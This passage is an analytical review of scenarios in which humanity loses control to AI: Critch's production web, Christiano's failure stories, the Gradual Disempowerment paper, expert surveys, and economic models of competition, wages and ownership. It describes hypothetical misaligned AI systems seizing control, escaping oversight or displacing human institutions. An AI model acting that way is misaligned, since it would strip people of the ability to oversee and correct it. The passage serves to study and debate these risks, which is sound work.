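Clarke and Martin also argued that the two failures are connected. AI with a worse target causes more visible accidents before people lose control, so competitive pressure must be stronger for people to keep deploying it. The production web story therefore requires very strong competition, while a story with better-aligned AI requires less. These comparisons are rough. Clarke and Martin first suggested that Christiano's 2021 story needed somewhat stronger competition, or faster progress, than part 1, but in the follow-up they judged its competition to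 be weaker because people in that story cooperate so much on repairs.

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell instead sorted risks by who is accountable. They identified six types by asking whether the people whose actions led to the harm were a unified group and whether they acted deliberately.

1. Nobody in particular is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm.
2. The makers did not expect the technology to have a large effect, as when a research prototype leaks.
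3. The makers expected a large effect but thought it would be good.
4. The makers knowingly let the harm happen as a side effect of seeking something else, such as profit.
5. Criminals use AI to do harm on purpose.
6. States use AI to do harm, in war or in policing.

The production web belongs to the first type. Christiano's 2021 story probably does too, since thousands of systems from many makers contribute to the ending, all of them misaligned. A catastrophe can therefore be an alignment failure in Clarke and Martin's scheme and have nobody to blame in Critch and Russell's. Clarke and Martin's description would help an engineer more because it identifies what the machines were trained to do wrong, while Critch and Russell's would help a legislator more because it shows when no company is guilty, in which case a law that punishes guilty companies would not help much.

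### What researchers thought in 2020

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) reported how likely researchers found some of these stories. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 people working on AI safety or governance, most of them at leading organisations in the field, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

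The first scenario was a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. The second and third were the two parts of *What failure looks like*. The fourth was a war between humans that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI.

The median answer for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for the rest. Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar averages. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

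The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. About 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario with a single hostile system since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that this may only mean people had come to expect some other disaster first.

The survey took place before Critch and Christiano published their 2021 stories, so respondents could not choose the production web. Those who believed in something like it might have chosen part 1, war or "other scenarios". Respondents also had to divide their probability between causes, which is awkward for anyone who thinks a catastrophe needs two causes at once. Clarke acknowledged in a later comment that the scenarios overlapped, and was confident that some kinds of improved cooperation would make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely.

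More recent surveys have asked other groups broader questions. In the third survey by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined why estimates differ much more widely among researchers such as Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. These estimates cover the total danger, so people who agree on them may still disagree about whether one AI system or many would cause the catastrophe.

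## Gradual disempowerment: the argument since 2025

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimated that humanity has about an 85% chance of not surviving the development of AI. He attributed 35 percentage points to a sudden loss of control over one of the first AGI systems (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) and the other 50 to a slower process he called *industrial dehumanization*. In this process, people keep control of the first AGI, but automated industries gradually form a self-sufficient economy like the production web, and humanity dies out through pollution, exhausted resources, war, or all three.

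Critch explained in the comments that the two figures do not overlap. If machines build that economy after escaping human control, the outcome counts toward the 35%. His numbers therefore imply that if humanity gets safely through the arrival of AGI (a 65% chance), it still has about a three in four chance of dying out. He expected the slow process to become unstoppable most likely between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die in the decade after that. These are personal judgements, and he did not show how he reached them.

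Critch referred readers to his 2021 post and added another reason why nobody would stop such an economy from forming. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of people would knowingly accept machines as humanity's successors, an attitude he called *successionism*, and that automation would make this minority steadily more powerful. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already felt this way. AI systems that obeyed these developers perfectly could still help to end humanity. The evidence is thin, because Critch was counting people he happened to meet, and someone who tells a colleague that humanity doesn't deserve to survive won't necessarily run a company on that basis.

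Critch's remedy was to strengthen industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that rich companies would have a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. He had started a business that helps patients collect their medical records and prepare for appointments. One commenter asked how people could keep the law on their side once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that they couldn't. He replied that humans had to keep some power over machines, and that patients still had some as the healthcare industry's customers. Another commenter thought political support would be easy to get, because most wealth and power belongs to people who strongly oppose extinction, but that it would be harder to get them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it.

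Both exchanges depend on where human power comes from. Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, examined this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) with Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan and David Duvenaud. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles step by step. That July, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the same argument to machine-learning researchers at the ICML conference in *Position* (2025).

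### Why institutions serve people at all

People keep institutions working for them in two ways. Some of their control is *explicit*: they vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The rest is *implicit* and exists because institutions cannot run without people. A ruler who despises his soldiers still has to feed them, or he will soon have no army. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than elections to keep governments working for people. They suspect people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

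"Gradual Disempowerment" calls an institution aligned if it broadly produces what people want, a wider sense of the word than intent alignment. It doesn't claim that existing institutions are fair. Governments have seized property and committed genocide, but all of them have relied on people, and the paper holds that this reliance eventually brings down a system that can't meet basic human needs. AI could remove that limit. For this to happen, it would be enough for each machine to do the job its operator gave it, without deceiving anyone or seeking power.

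### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour. You can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because someone pays you for your work. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and people's spending has less influence on what companies produce.

*Gradual Disempowerment* answers the objection that similar predictions about new machines have been wrong for centuries. It argues that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. AI may come to do both, leaving people no harder task to move to. Whether this reply works depends on how general AI becomes.

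Competition pushes firms to automate, as in Critch's stories, and the paper describes other pressures. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, but needs years to train an expert. Firms that employ people must also pay payroll taxes and obey minimum-wage and safety laws, most of which have no equivalent for AI. Expectations of automation add to the pressure. If everyone thinks AI will soon do the accounts, firms train fewer accountants and students avoid the subject. The resulting shortage of good accountants makes the AI more necessary.

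Wages may give little warning of disempowerment. In a simple model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Several years of rising wages would therefore be consistent with both this argument and the more optimistic view that AI makes workers more valuable.

### Culture

The paper treats ideas, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread. Some, such as recipes and money, spread because they help people, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. All of them have needed human minds to carry them, which has limited the harm they do. For example, a movement that told its followers to stop eating would lose the people who spread it.

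AI can already write and recommend cultural works, and may increasingly be their audience too. A destructive ideology could then keep spreading with few human believers. AI could also try out variations on a message far faster than people can, leaving people less time to learn caution than they had with spam and social media. Demand would come from ordinary users, because most people do not have a friend with unlimited patience and an AI companion can be one.

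The paper's real example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. So a cultural pattern can persist in AI models even though none of their developers wanted it. But Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney did little harm. Companies also now adjust their products to suppress it, which suggests that people can still intervene when they notice such a pattern.

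*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture. People form their values through culture and use them to govern, so a damaged culture leads to bad politics, then poor regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which damages culture further. As evidence, the paper says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites a 2014 book chapter, which is too early to show the algorithms' effects over the following decade. The chain could just as easily start in the economy, and the original paper does not say which part would come first.

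### States

*Gradual Disempowerment* draws on Charles Tilly's work on how states formed to argue that governments' need for taxes, soldiers and officials pushed rulers to educate their people and give them political rights. The same pressure exists in dictatorships. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools under authoritarian rule, and the paper counts this among the reasons both became democracies about two generations later.

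*Rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are the closest thing to a test of this argument. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens, tend to be less accountable to them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, many more countries might become like them. The comparison supports the argument, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive the change.

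Governments have to worry that soldiers and police officers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. With automated forces, governments would worry less, and with better surveillance they could break up protests before they started. If AI systems draft and interpret legislation, it may also grow too complicated for citizens to challenge a decision without an AI system's help.

A commenter on one of Kulveit's later posts raised a good objection. If institutions looked after only the people they need, modern economies would not support so many people who produce nothing that anyone can sell, such as the very old and the severely ill. Another commenter answered that these people have relatives who work and care about them, and that societies have in many cases killed people they considered useless. Workers also expect to be old themselves one day. But both protections come from other humans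 who still have power, so they would weaken if nearly everyone became unnecessary at once.

### Why the parts might fail together

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can influence one another in harmful ways as well as correct one another's failures. The state can tax AI companies and share out the money, and voters can replace a government that doesn't. But tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape public opinion and the law. AI companies already have a commercial interest in opposing some kinds of regulation, and the richer they become, the more they can spend on opposing it.

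Even a successful fix can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government replaces lost wages with a monthly payment to everyone. Nobody goes hungry, but people now depend for their income on a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

In a hypothetical case where people's work provides 80% of a government's revenue, a strike that halves this contribution costs the government 40% of its budget. If AI companies later provide 95% of revenue and people's work provides the other 5%, a strike that halves people's contribution costs the government only 2.5%. The strikers have the same legal rights in both cases, but the government has much less reason to listen to them in the second.

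In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit wrote that people often respond to the argument with a *shell game*, always moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. When he said workers might lose their economic power, they said the state would redistribute. When he said the state might stop responding to its citizens, they said democratic culture would prevent it, and when he turned to culture, they pointed to the economy or the state again. Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they work as a defence only if at least one institution keeps serving people for a reason that doesn't depend on their labour.

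Constitutional courts or a strong public belief in equal rights might be such an institution. The paper gives reasons to expect pressure on both, but it does not measure how strong that pressure would be or how much they could withstand. It argues more convincingly that a joint failure is possible than that one is likely.

The paper distinguishes a milder outcome, *relative* disempowerment, from an *absolute* one.

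| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | People are rich by today's standards but direct a shrinking share of resources | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them |
| **Culture** | Human art thrives but has little influence on the wider culture | Most culture passes between machines, or manipulates people for ends they don't understand |
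| **State** | Crime is low and services are good, but votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat, under laws they cannot follow |

The authors compare humanity in the milder cultural outcome to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the countries around them. In the economy, relative disempowerment could become absolute through prices. Someone whose income doubles while everyone else's grows a hundredfold can buy more computer games than before, but may lose every auction for farmland.

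### Why it might be permanent

A society normally corrects its mistakes through strikes, elections, lawsuits or, as a last resort, revolt. People would be losing these same powers, so by the time the mistake was obvious they might have little power left to correct it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be effectively irreversible. They also think it could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a great deal of land and energy.

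*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently, which this conclusion combines. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. Having little influence at one moment is weak evidence that people will never regain it. Subjects of many absolute monarchies had almost no say in government, but their descendants gained one, partly because rulers needed them. The 2025 paper predicts that this dependence will change, but permanence is a much stronger claim than loss, and the case for it rests entirely on that one difference from the past.

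The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has a related account, in which lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down society until some shock makes it collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require a collapse, because society could keep functioning while no longer serving people.

Jedlička criticises both accounts for leaving out how people interpret what is happening to them. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, whatever condition it was in before. Jedlička argues that, similarly, the expectation that AI will make people powerless could cause a major political upheaval well before AI could actually disempower them. He calls this upheaval a *social singularity*. It might stop the process or split countries onto different paths, and it might also be dangerous in itself. The argument weakens the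 paper's picture of a smooth decline, but it gives less support to the idea that people would keep their power through the upheaval.

### Remedies

*Gradual Disempowerment* groups its proposals under four headings, the first of which is measurement. Governments could track AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. The aim would be to detect a loss of human influence while people could still reverse it.

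The second group of measures would limit AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue could pay for human participation in important industries. The authors expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and a country that gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't.

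Third, people could strengthen their own influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that speak for individuals. But if AI-driven culture is already manipulating voters, giving them more direct control of the state spreads the damage.

The last group is research into what the authors call *ecosystem alignment*, which means keeping a whole society of people and machines working for human ends. The term names a problem more than a solution, and the authors acknowledge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the paper, is even more pessimistic and finds all the known options horrible.

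### What changed from Critch's account

Christiano had asked why companies in the production web would stop benefiting their shareholders. The 2025 paper fills this gap by starting from the question of why institutions benefit anyone, so its argument also applies to people who own no shares. It gives separate reasons why culture and the state could drift away from human interests, whereas in most of Critch's stories governments fail to keep up with the companies.

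The gradual disempowerment argument also depends less on the number of powers. It still relies heavily on competition, but even a single world government would have less reason to look after its citizens once machines did its work. Critch's remedy of reducing competitive pressure would not be enough in that case.

Kulveit and colleagues leave out some of Critch's ideas. They do not retell the process with the roles rearranged or tell a continuous story from the present to the disaster. One commenter who enjoyed the paper missed having such a story and had hoped for an expanded version of Critch and Russell's *TASRA*. Without a story, it is harder to look for the step that would fail, as Christiano did with the production web. Every version in 2021 ended in extinction, which is now only one possible outcome.

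### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

A profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*, lists several reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. One is that advanced AI may solve it. If people avoid the other dangers, they will have very capable systems to help them understand what is happening and decide what to do. Kulveit often heard a version of this from alignment researchers, who told him that either aligned AI would deal with the problem later or humanity was doomed anyway.

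*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* concedes that disempowerment may be just another problem that better thinking can solve, and that it would be unfair to dismiss the objection as keeping humans in control by having them do exactly what AI tells them. It replies that the objection assumes each person has a loyal AI system, while the most capable systems will probably come from large companies and governments and serve whatever those organisations have become by then. If weaker AI has already reduced the role of people inside these organisations, the systems they build may be loyal to institutions that no longer have much use for the public.

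A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. In the profile's example, a company board tries to overrule its AI's business strategy, and the share price plummets because the AI's strategy was better.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that this may start before AI can run a company. People will probably first have to compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those using AI work faster but their output reflects human values less well, they can still win the market. The work then drifts away from what people care about, even though a person approves each piece.

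Much of this dispute depends on timing. Trustworthy AI advice would help people most while they can still strike, vote out a government and withhold taxes. If very capable aligned AI arrives that early, the researchers whom Kulveit criticises are probably right. His argument requires a long period in which AI can replace people but is either not capable enough or not loyal enough to help them escape disempowerment.

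### Would owners keep their power?

A person who owns shares in AI companies does not need a job. One commenter on Kulveit's post expected that no powerful society would give AI systems property rights until people were confident the systems were aligned. AI might run entire firms by then, but the profits would still belong to humans.

The paper answers with the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is a poor defence when the economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy owned most of what was valuable before the industrial revolution and still lost its power to entrepreneurs. This is a useful warning, but the aristocrats lost to other people, and many of their families remained rich. The example is better evidence that today's owners could lose their position than that humans as a group would lose theirs.

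A better answer may be that property is only as safe as the state that protects it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses mathematical models to study how long AI would keep treating people well once it no longer needed them. Laws that still bound the AI would protect people, but whether those laws last depends on how much the AI would lose by breaking with them, compared with what it can produce. For example, a court that can cost an AI-run firm a million dollars has real power over it if the firm earns two million, but almost none if it earns a trillion.

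People could also keep control of something the AI depends on, such as its chips or its electricity. In one computed example, a small group holds this *chokepoint*, and everyone else's welfare depends on how the group treats them. If human productivity rises as fast as AI's abilities, however, people can do well even when the AI is only imperfectly aligned. So ownership could protect owners as long as somebody can enforce it, but it does little for families without shares.

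### Would something faster happen first?

Some readers thought gradual disempowerment would be too slow to matter. One wrote that he expected a faster takeoff and more concentrated power, and didn't see how today's institutions would survive long enough to decay. A misaligned system might take control first, or a small group of people might use AI to seize a country.

Kulveit agreed that gradual disempowerment matters most in futures where no rapid loss of control comes first. He also thought that the gradual process makes coups more likely. The paper's discussion of the army explains that a general who wants to seize power today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, an obstacle that automated forces would remove. Preventing gradual disempowerment could therefore help to prevent a coup. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* similarly says that other disasters may well come first,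 but any world that avoids them would still face gradual disempowerment.

The word "gradual" may also be misleading. Another commenter pointed out that at the current pace of progress, the whole process could take between a few months and several years. At that speed, gradual disempowerment would be hard to distinguish from a slow takeover, and institutions would have very little time to react to either.

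### Is this misalignment under another name?

Kulveit complained that people often avoided the argument by treating it as a story they already knew, such as a multipolar scenario or Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems. He called this a *flinch* and partly blamed the incentives of AI companies and safety researchers, whose plans and careers depend on other views of the risk. One reader objected that most people simply hear a short summary, find it unlikely and move on, as they do with most theories. He had done so himself after reading the executive summary. The flinch is not evidence for or against the argument, whatever causes it.

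Intent alignment is the more useful test for comparing this argument with older accounts because, as in Critch's exchange with Kosoy, calling every bad outcome misalignment would settle nothing. An AI system that designs an efficient surveillance network for a government is intent-aligned if the government wanted one. Better alignment methods would make it do the job more faithfully. The problem is that the government no longer needs its citizens' consent, and no change to the AI's training would restore that need.

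The argument overlaps with Christiano's 2019 story, which the 2025 paper cites, wherever an institution's leaders want something good and AI pursues a measurable substitute. Better alignment would help in those cases.

One commenter doubted that aligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. He couldn't see how every human would die or lose control if alignment were solved, because at least a few people would be giving the orders. Another replied that those few might soon become unrecognisable. He imagined one person who rises to the top by caring more and more about growth until they want nothing else, while five others spend their lives drugged. The first commenter thought the survivors would more likely live as very rich people with servants, but offered no guarantees about anyone else.

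In both versions, most of humanity has permanently lost its say. Whether that counts as humanity losing control of its future depends on whether half a dozen people can represent humanity, and few others would agree that they can. But some kinds of handover might be welcome. The 80,000 Hours profile mentions a happy society managed by benevolent AI, and the possibility that people will one day choose to leave the future to machines they regard as worthy descendants. The risk it describes is a handover that nobody chose, perhaps to machines without conscious experience.

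### Can cooperation outcompete erosion?

In January 2026 Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with five others, sketched a way to avoid gradual disempowerment in *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Ammann fears two opposite failures: a single actor dominating everyone else, and competition wearing away whatever doesn't help people win. She doubts that a society can easily tell which is closer, so it could run into one while avoiding the other.

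Ammann questions an assumption behind the second failure, that decent behaviour is a handicap. Honesty and respect for others make it easier to reach and keep agreements, and groups that cooperate well can outperform groups that don't. Ammann therefore hopes for coalitions of people and AI systems that share the gains from cooperation and invest in defending themselves, until even a very powerful actor would rather join than attack.

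This works only if defence takes few enough resources to leave some for everything else, and if nobody has a decisive advantage. Ammann's best guess is that defence does have the advantage over attack, since in a vast universe expanding elsewhere may take fewer resources than fighting. A commenter replied that algae grow into a contested pond even when there is open water further on. An actor that copies itself quickly enough might do the same.

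Ammann accepts that the rich would gain most from such a system, but suggests that this might be tolerable. If Alice starts with two units of resources, Bob starts with one, and both double every year, then Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. The example leaves out people who start with nothing and so have nothing to double. It also assumes that Alice and Bob want things whose supply can grow. The supply of land does not double every year, and Alice could always outbid Bob for a field.

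## How fast does competition remove human influence?

In the 2021 comment thread, Christiano accepted that competition favours whoever devotes the fewest resources to anything except getting ahead. But he thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would take very few resources, and that the pressure Critch described was therefore "too weak to do anything before the end of time" unless alignment turned out to be hard. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he expected groups that ignored human values to overtake the rest quickly in the early part of a multipolar takeoff.

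### The 95% saver

Christiano gave an example in which everyone else saves and reinvests 99% of their income, while you save only 95% because you want to live well. He estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000 times larger.

The fall is smaller than Christiano estimates, which strengthens his point. If everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to saving, your wealth grows at 95/99 of the economy's rate. After the economy has grown by a factor *G*, you hold your original share times *G*^(−0.04/0.99). For *G* = 10,000, this multiplier is about 0.69, so you have lost about 31% of your share. You would lose half of your original share only after the economy had grown by a factor of about 28 million. Christiano's estimate would fit someone who saves about 91.5%.

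| Your saving rate, when the average is 99% | Part of your share left after 10,000-fold growth | Growth that halves your share |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% | about 6 × 10^29 times |
| 95% | 69% | about 28 million times |
| 90% | 43% | about 2,000 times |
| 50% | 1% | about 4 times |

At 3% growth a year, the 95% saver would take about 580 years to lose half its share of the economy. If the economy doubled every year, this would take about 25 years, which is within a lifetime. But by then the saver would be about 14 million times richer than at the start.

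The cost of supporting people need not stay at a fixed percentage of income, either. Suppose you spend a fixed sum on people every year, equal to 5% of your first year's income, while a rival who starts with the same wealth spends nothing. As your income grows, the sum soon becomes trivial, and your wealth relative to your rival's falls towards 95% and levels off. If the sum grows half as fast as your rival's wealth, you end up at 90%. Christiano concluded that a society could give everyone a rapidly rising quality of life for a small fraction of its initial wealth. He also cited Carl Shulman's argument that a civilisation that cares about happy lives could choose to settle the stars almost as fast as one that cares only about spreading.

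### A, A′ and B

Critch replied with a story meant to show how advantages too small to alarm anyone could add up. A ruthless subculture, A′, rises within culture A, and culture B lets a similar one grow to keep up. The shift towards A′ is too subtle for the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. By the time A′ has made A productive enough to threaten B, A's leaders can no longer suppress A′. The people who end up in charge eventually lose control of their own existence too, whether on purpose or through carelessness.

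Christiano calculated that reinvesting what B spends on its people would gain A′ far too little to put it ahead, so he asked what other advantage it would have. Critch answered that when people in B want more influence, their easiest option will often be to invest in A′ or copy its methods. He argued that groups like A′ would then multiply and could coordinate because they all want power, and that A′ would have good reason to hide from B where this was heading. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage by that stage, but still asked what made it worth copying.

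The size of the initial advantage matters a great deal. Suppose A′ earns 11% a year on its investments, B earns 10%, and both reinvest everything. By the time A′ has grown 10,000-fold, B's size relative to A′ has fallen to 43% of what it was. The same decline would occur if they earned equal returns but B saved 90% of them and A′ saved 99%. If A′ earned twice B's return, B's relative size would fall to 1% of what it was. A lasting difference in returns therefore shrinks B's relative size much more than the difference in saving that Christiano considered.

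But B could copy the productive methods without the values, because a robot factory runs equally well for a kind owner. Critch's argument requires a method that works only for people who stop caring about the consequences. The best candidate in his writing is a company's board giving up its check-ins, because a rival that keeps such meetings cannot match that company's speed. Neither of them tried to estimate how large that gain would be or how long it would last.

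### Are uniform values an advantage?

Critch's claim that groups like A′ would coordinate well draws on an idea from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, begins by observing that companies grow to a certain size and then stop. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. But their employees want different things, so they withhold information, protect their careers and need managers to watch them. The resulting costs rise faster than the number of employees. If every worker were an AI system loyal to the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear, and the company could grow much larger.

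Monopolies can also gain by merging. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make and its only manufacturer charges $30. A robot maker that would get $20 of value from one more chip doesn't buy it. If the two companies had one owner, the robot maker would get the chip at cost and the owner would be $10 better off. Dai thought it plausible that some countries would recognize this advantage, put their whole economy under one AI, perhaps one loyal to a single leader, and then outcompete countries that refused to do the same.

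In Dai's argument, groups that share one set of values have an advantage, whatever those values are. A country whose AI systems all served its citizens through an elected government could in principle have the same advantage as a dictatorship. In practice, people in free societies want different things, so the pressure Dai describes would work against those societies. That pressure would also tend to leave fewer and larger powers, which makes it an odd basis for a scenario with many powers.

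Christiano doubted that the idea applied to the production web. Critch's argument depended on the production-minded parts of rival countries cooperating with each other better than the countries themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete case and imagined that the United States and China both have productive widget industries. If American firms shared their know-how with Chinese firms, both industries would make more widgets. But an American firm that gave its know-how away would do worse than one that charged for it, and charging would also benefit the United States most.

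Dai's loyal workers all have the same goal. Two firms that each want profit for themselves only have the same kind of goal, so they can still conflict, like two people who want the last seat on a train. Critch offered the example of two monopolies that agree to charge each other less because both gain, but firms that care about people can make such deals too. He also suggested that competition selects for the quick, simple parts of a company, and that these are less concerned with human survival than the whole company was. This could be true, since two firms can agree on a count of widgets more easily than on what makes a good life, but Critch gave no example.

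### When a small lead is enough

The saving arithmetic assumes that owners keep what they have. Christiano said that competition would most obviously do harm where property is insecure, as in a race to claim resources in space, or through war between blocs that save at different rates. In a race for unclaimed territory, a group that travels 1% more slowly may get nothing, whereas under the saving arithmetic it would lose only a small part of its share.

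War can magnify small differences in the same way. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell considers a war between forces so large that luck no longer helps the weaker side and whoever spends most almost always wins. The 95% saver, who keeps 69% of an equal rival's strength after 10,000-fold growth, would then probably lose everything. This assumes the weaker side has no other deterrent, but countries with small nuclear arsenals have so far been able to deter countries with large ones.

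Christiano thought taxes would help his side of the argument, because they usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in their saving. Companies might move to low-tax countries, but he expected that to happen even more slowly. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the move would be slow. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new money into the other. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if returns are 5% a year, and within a year if they are 100%.

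In both cases the investor's total capital has grown by only half. A government could lose much of its tax base after that much economic growth, whereas the 95% saver loses half only after 28-million-fold growth. The example assumes investors respond fully to a tax difference. Today many don't, partly because a factory needs skilled workers nearby, but Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove that obstacle.

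The arithmetic also assumes that the economy keeps growing. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge discussed Scott Alexander's worry that AI systems could copy themselves until competition was Malthusian, with each copy earning barely enough to keep running. Nobody would have a surplus to spend on people. If machines wear out at 10% a year and earn just enough to replace themselves, an owner who diverts 5% of that income to people loses 0.5% of the machines a year, and half of them in about 139 years. If machines wear out within a year, the owner loses 5% a year, and half in about 14 years. So values could disappear even without growth, and would disappear faster if machines wore out sooner.

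### Wages after full automation

Christiano's example is about someone who owns capital, but most people live mainly on wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed models in which machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. They found that such automation robustly raises growth and lowers the *labour share*, the fraction of national income that people earn by working.

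*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives a detailed model of an economy in which AI can do any job given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. Some work is essential to growth, such as producing food and energy. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Machines eventually take on all the essential work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. From then on, nobody earns more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job, so a human translator couldn't charge $50 an hour if a machine could do the work for $40.

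Total wages nevertheless stay at least as high as they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources efficiently, this move cannot increase total output, so the workers must already have been earning at least as much as they would produce in the zone. Restrepo notes that the proof fails if production in the zone also requires a scarce resource that the AI economy could use, such as land. Individual workers can also lose a lot. In one version of the transition, AI suddenly becomes able to do whole tasks, and wages for the affected skills drop immediately.

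Labour's share of output, however, approaches zero. Once wages reach their ceiling, the share shrinks by the same factor that output grows. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, labour's share is one ten-thousandth of what it was, while Christiano's 95% saver still has 69% of the original share. His arithmetic therefore gives good reason to think that people who own capital will keep much of their share, but very little reason to think so of people who own only their ability to work.

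In Restrepo's model, computing power must grow further before the decline reaches that stage. He cites estimates that the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that one human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and a machine may need far less computing than a brain does for the same job, so this comparison is a poor guide to timing.

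Restrepo comes closest to discussing human influence at the end of his paper. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Strikes work because the economy needs the people who stop working, so the people in his model could lose that leverage even while earning more than ever.

### Would people pay for human company?

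People may want some things, such as a concert or a football match, only because a human provides them. In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows that even a weak preference for human-provided goods can keep the labour share high. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* the quantity of human-made ones, and suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*). Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most one.

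The number of musicians is limited, so this example keeps *L* at 1 while the number of machines grows. Prices depend on how much satisfaction one more unit brings. People spend about 9% of their money on human-made goods when *K* is 1, about 52% when *K* is 5, and about 99% when *K* is 10, because another machine-made shirt is then worth almost nothing to them.

Trammell still thinks the labour share will probably approach zero. Other things will stay scarce as well, including natural beaches and patented goods. Some people may never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Enjoying a human performance also takes time, and if machines offer something much more absorbing, people may prefer it to a concert even when the ticket is free. The sector he looks at is also small to begin with. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the American economy, and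 wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%.

Even if the share stayed positive, it might go to a few stars, such as famous singers, whose income would not increase the bargaining power of a laid-off accountant.

### Who would own the machines?

Once nearly all income comes from owning assets, people's incomes depend mainly on what they owned at the start. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and about 42% held no shares in 2022, according to figures Trammell and Patel collected. Much of what poorer households do own is housing, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation.

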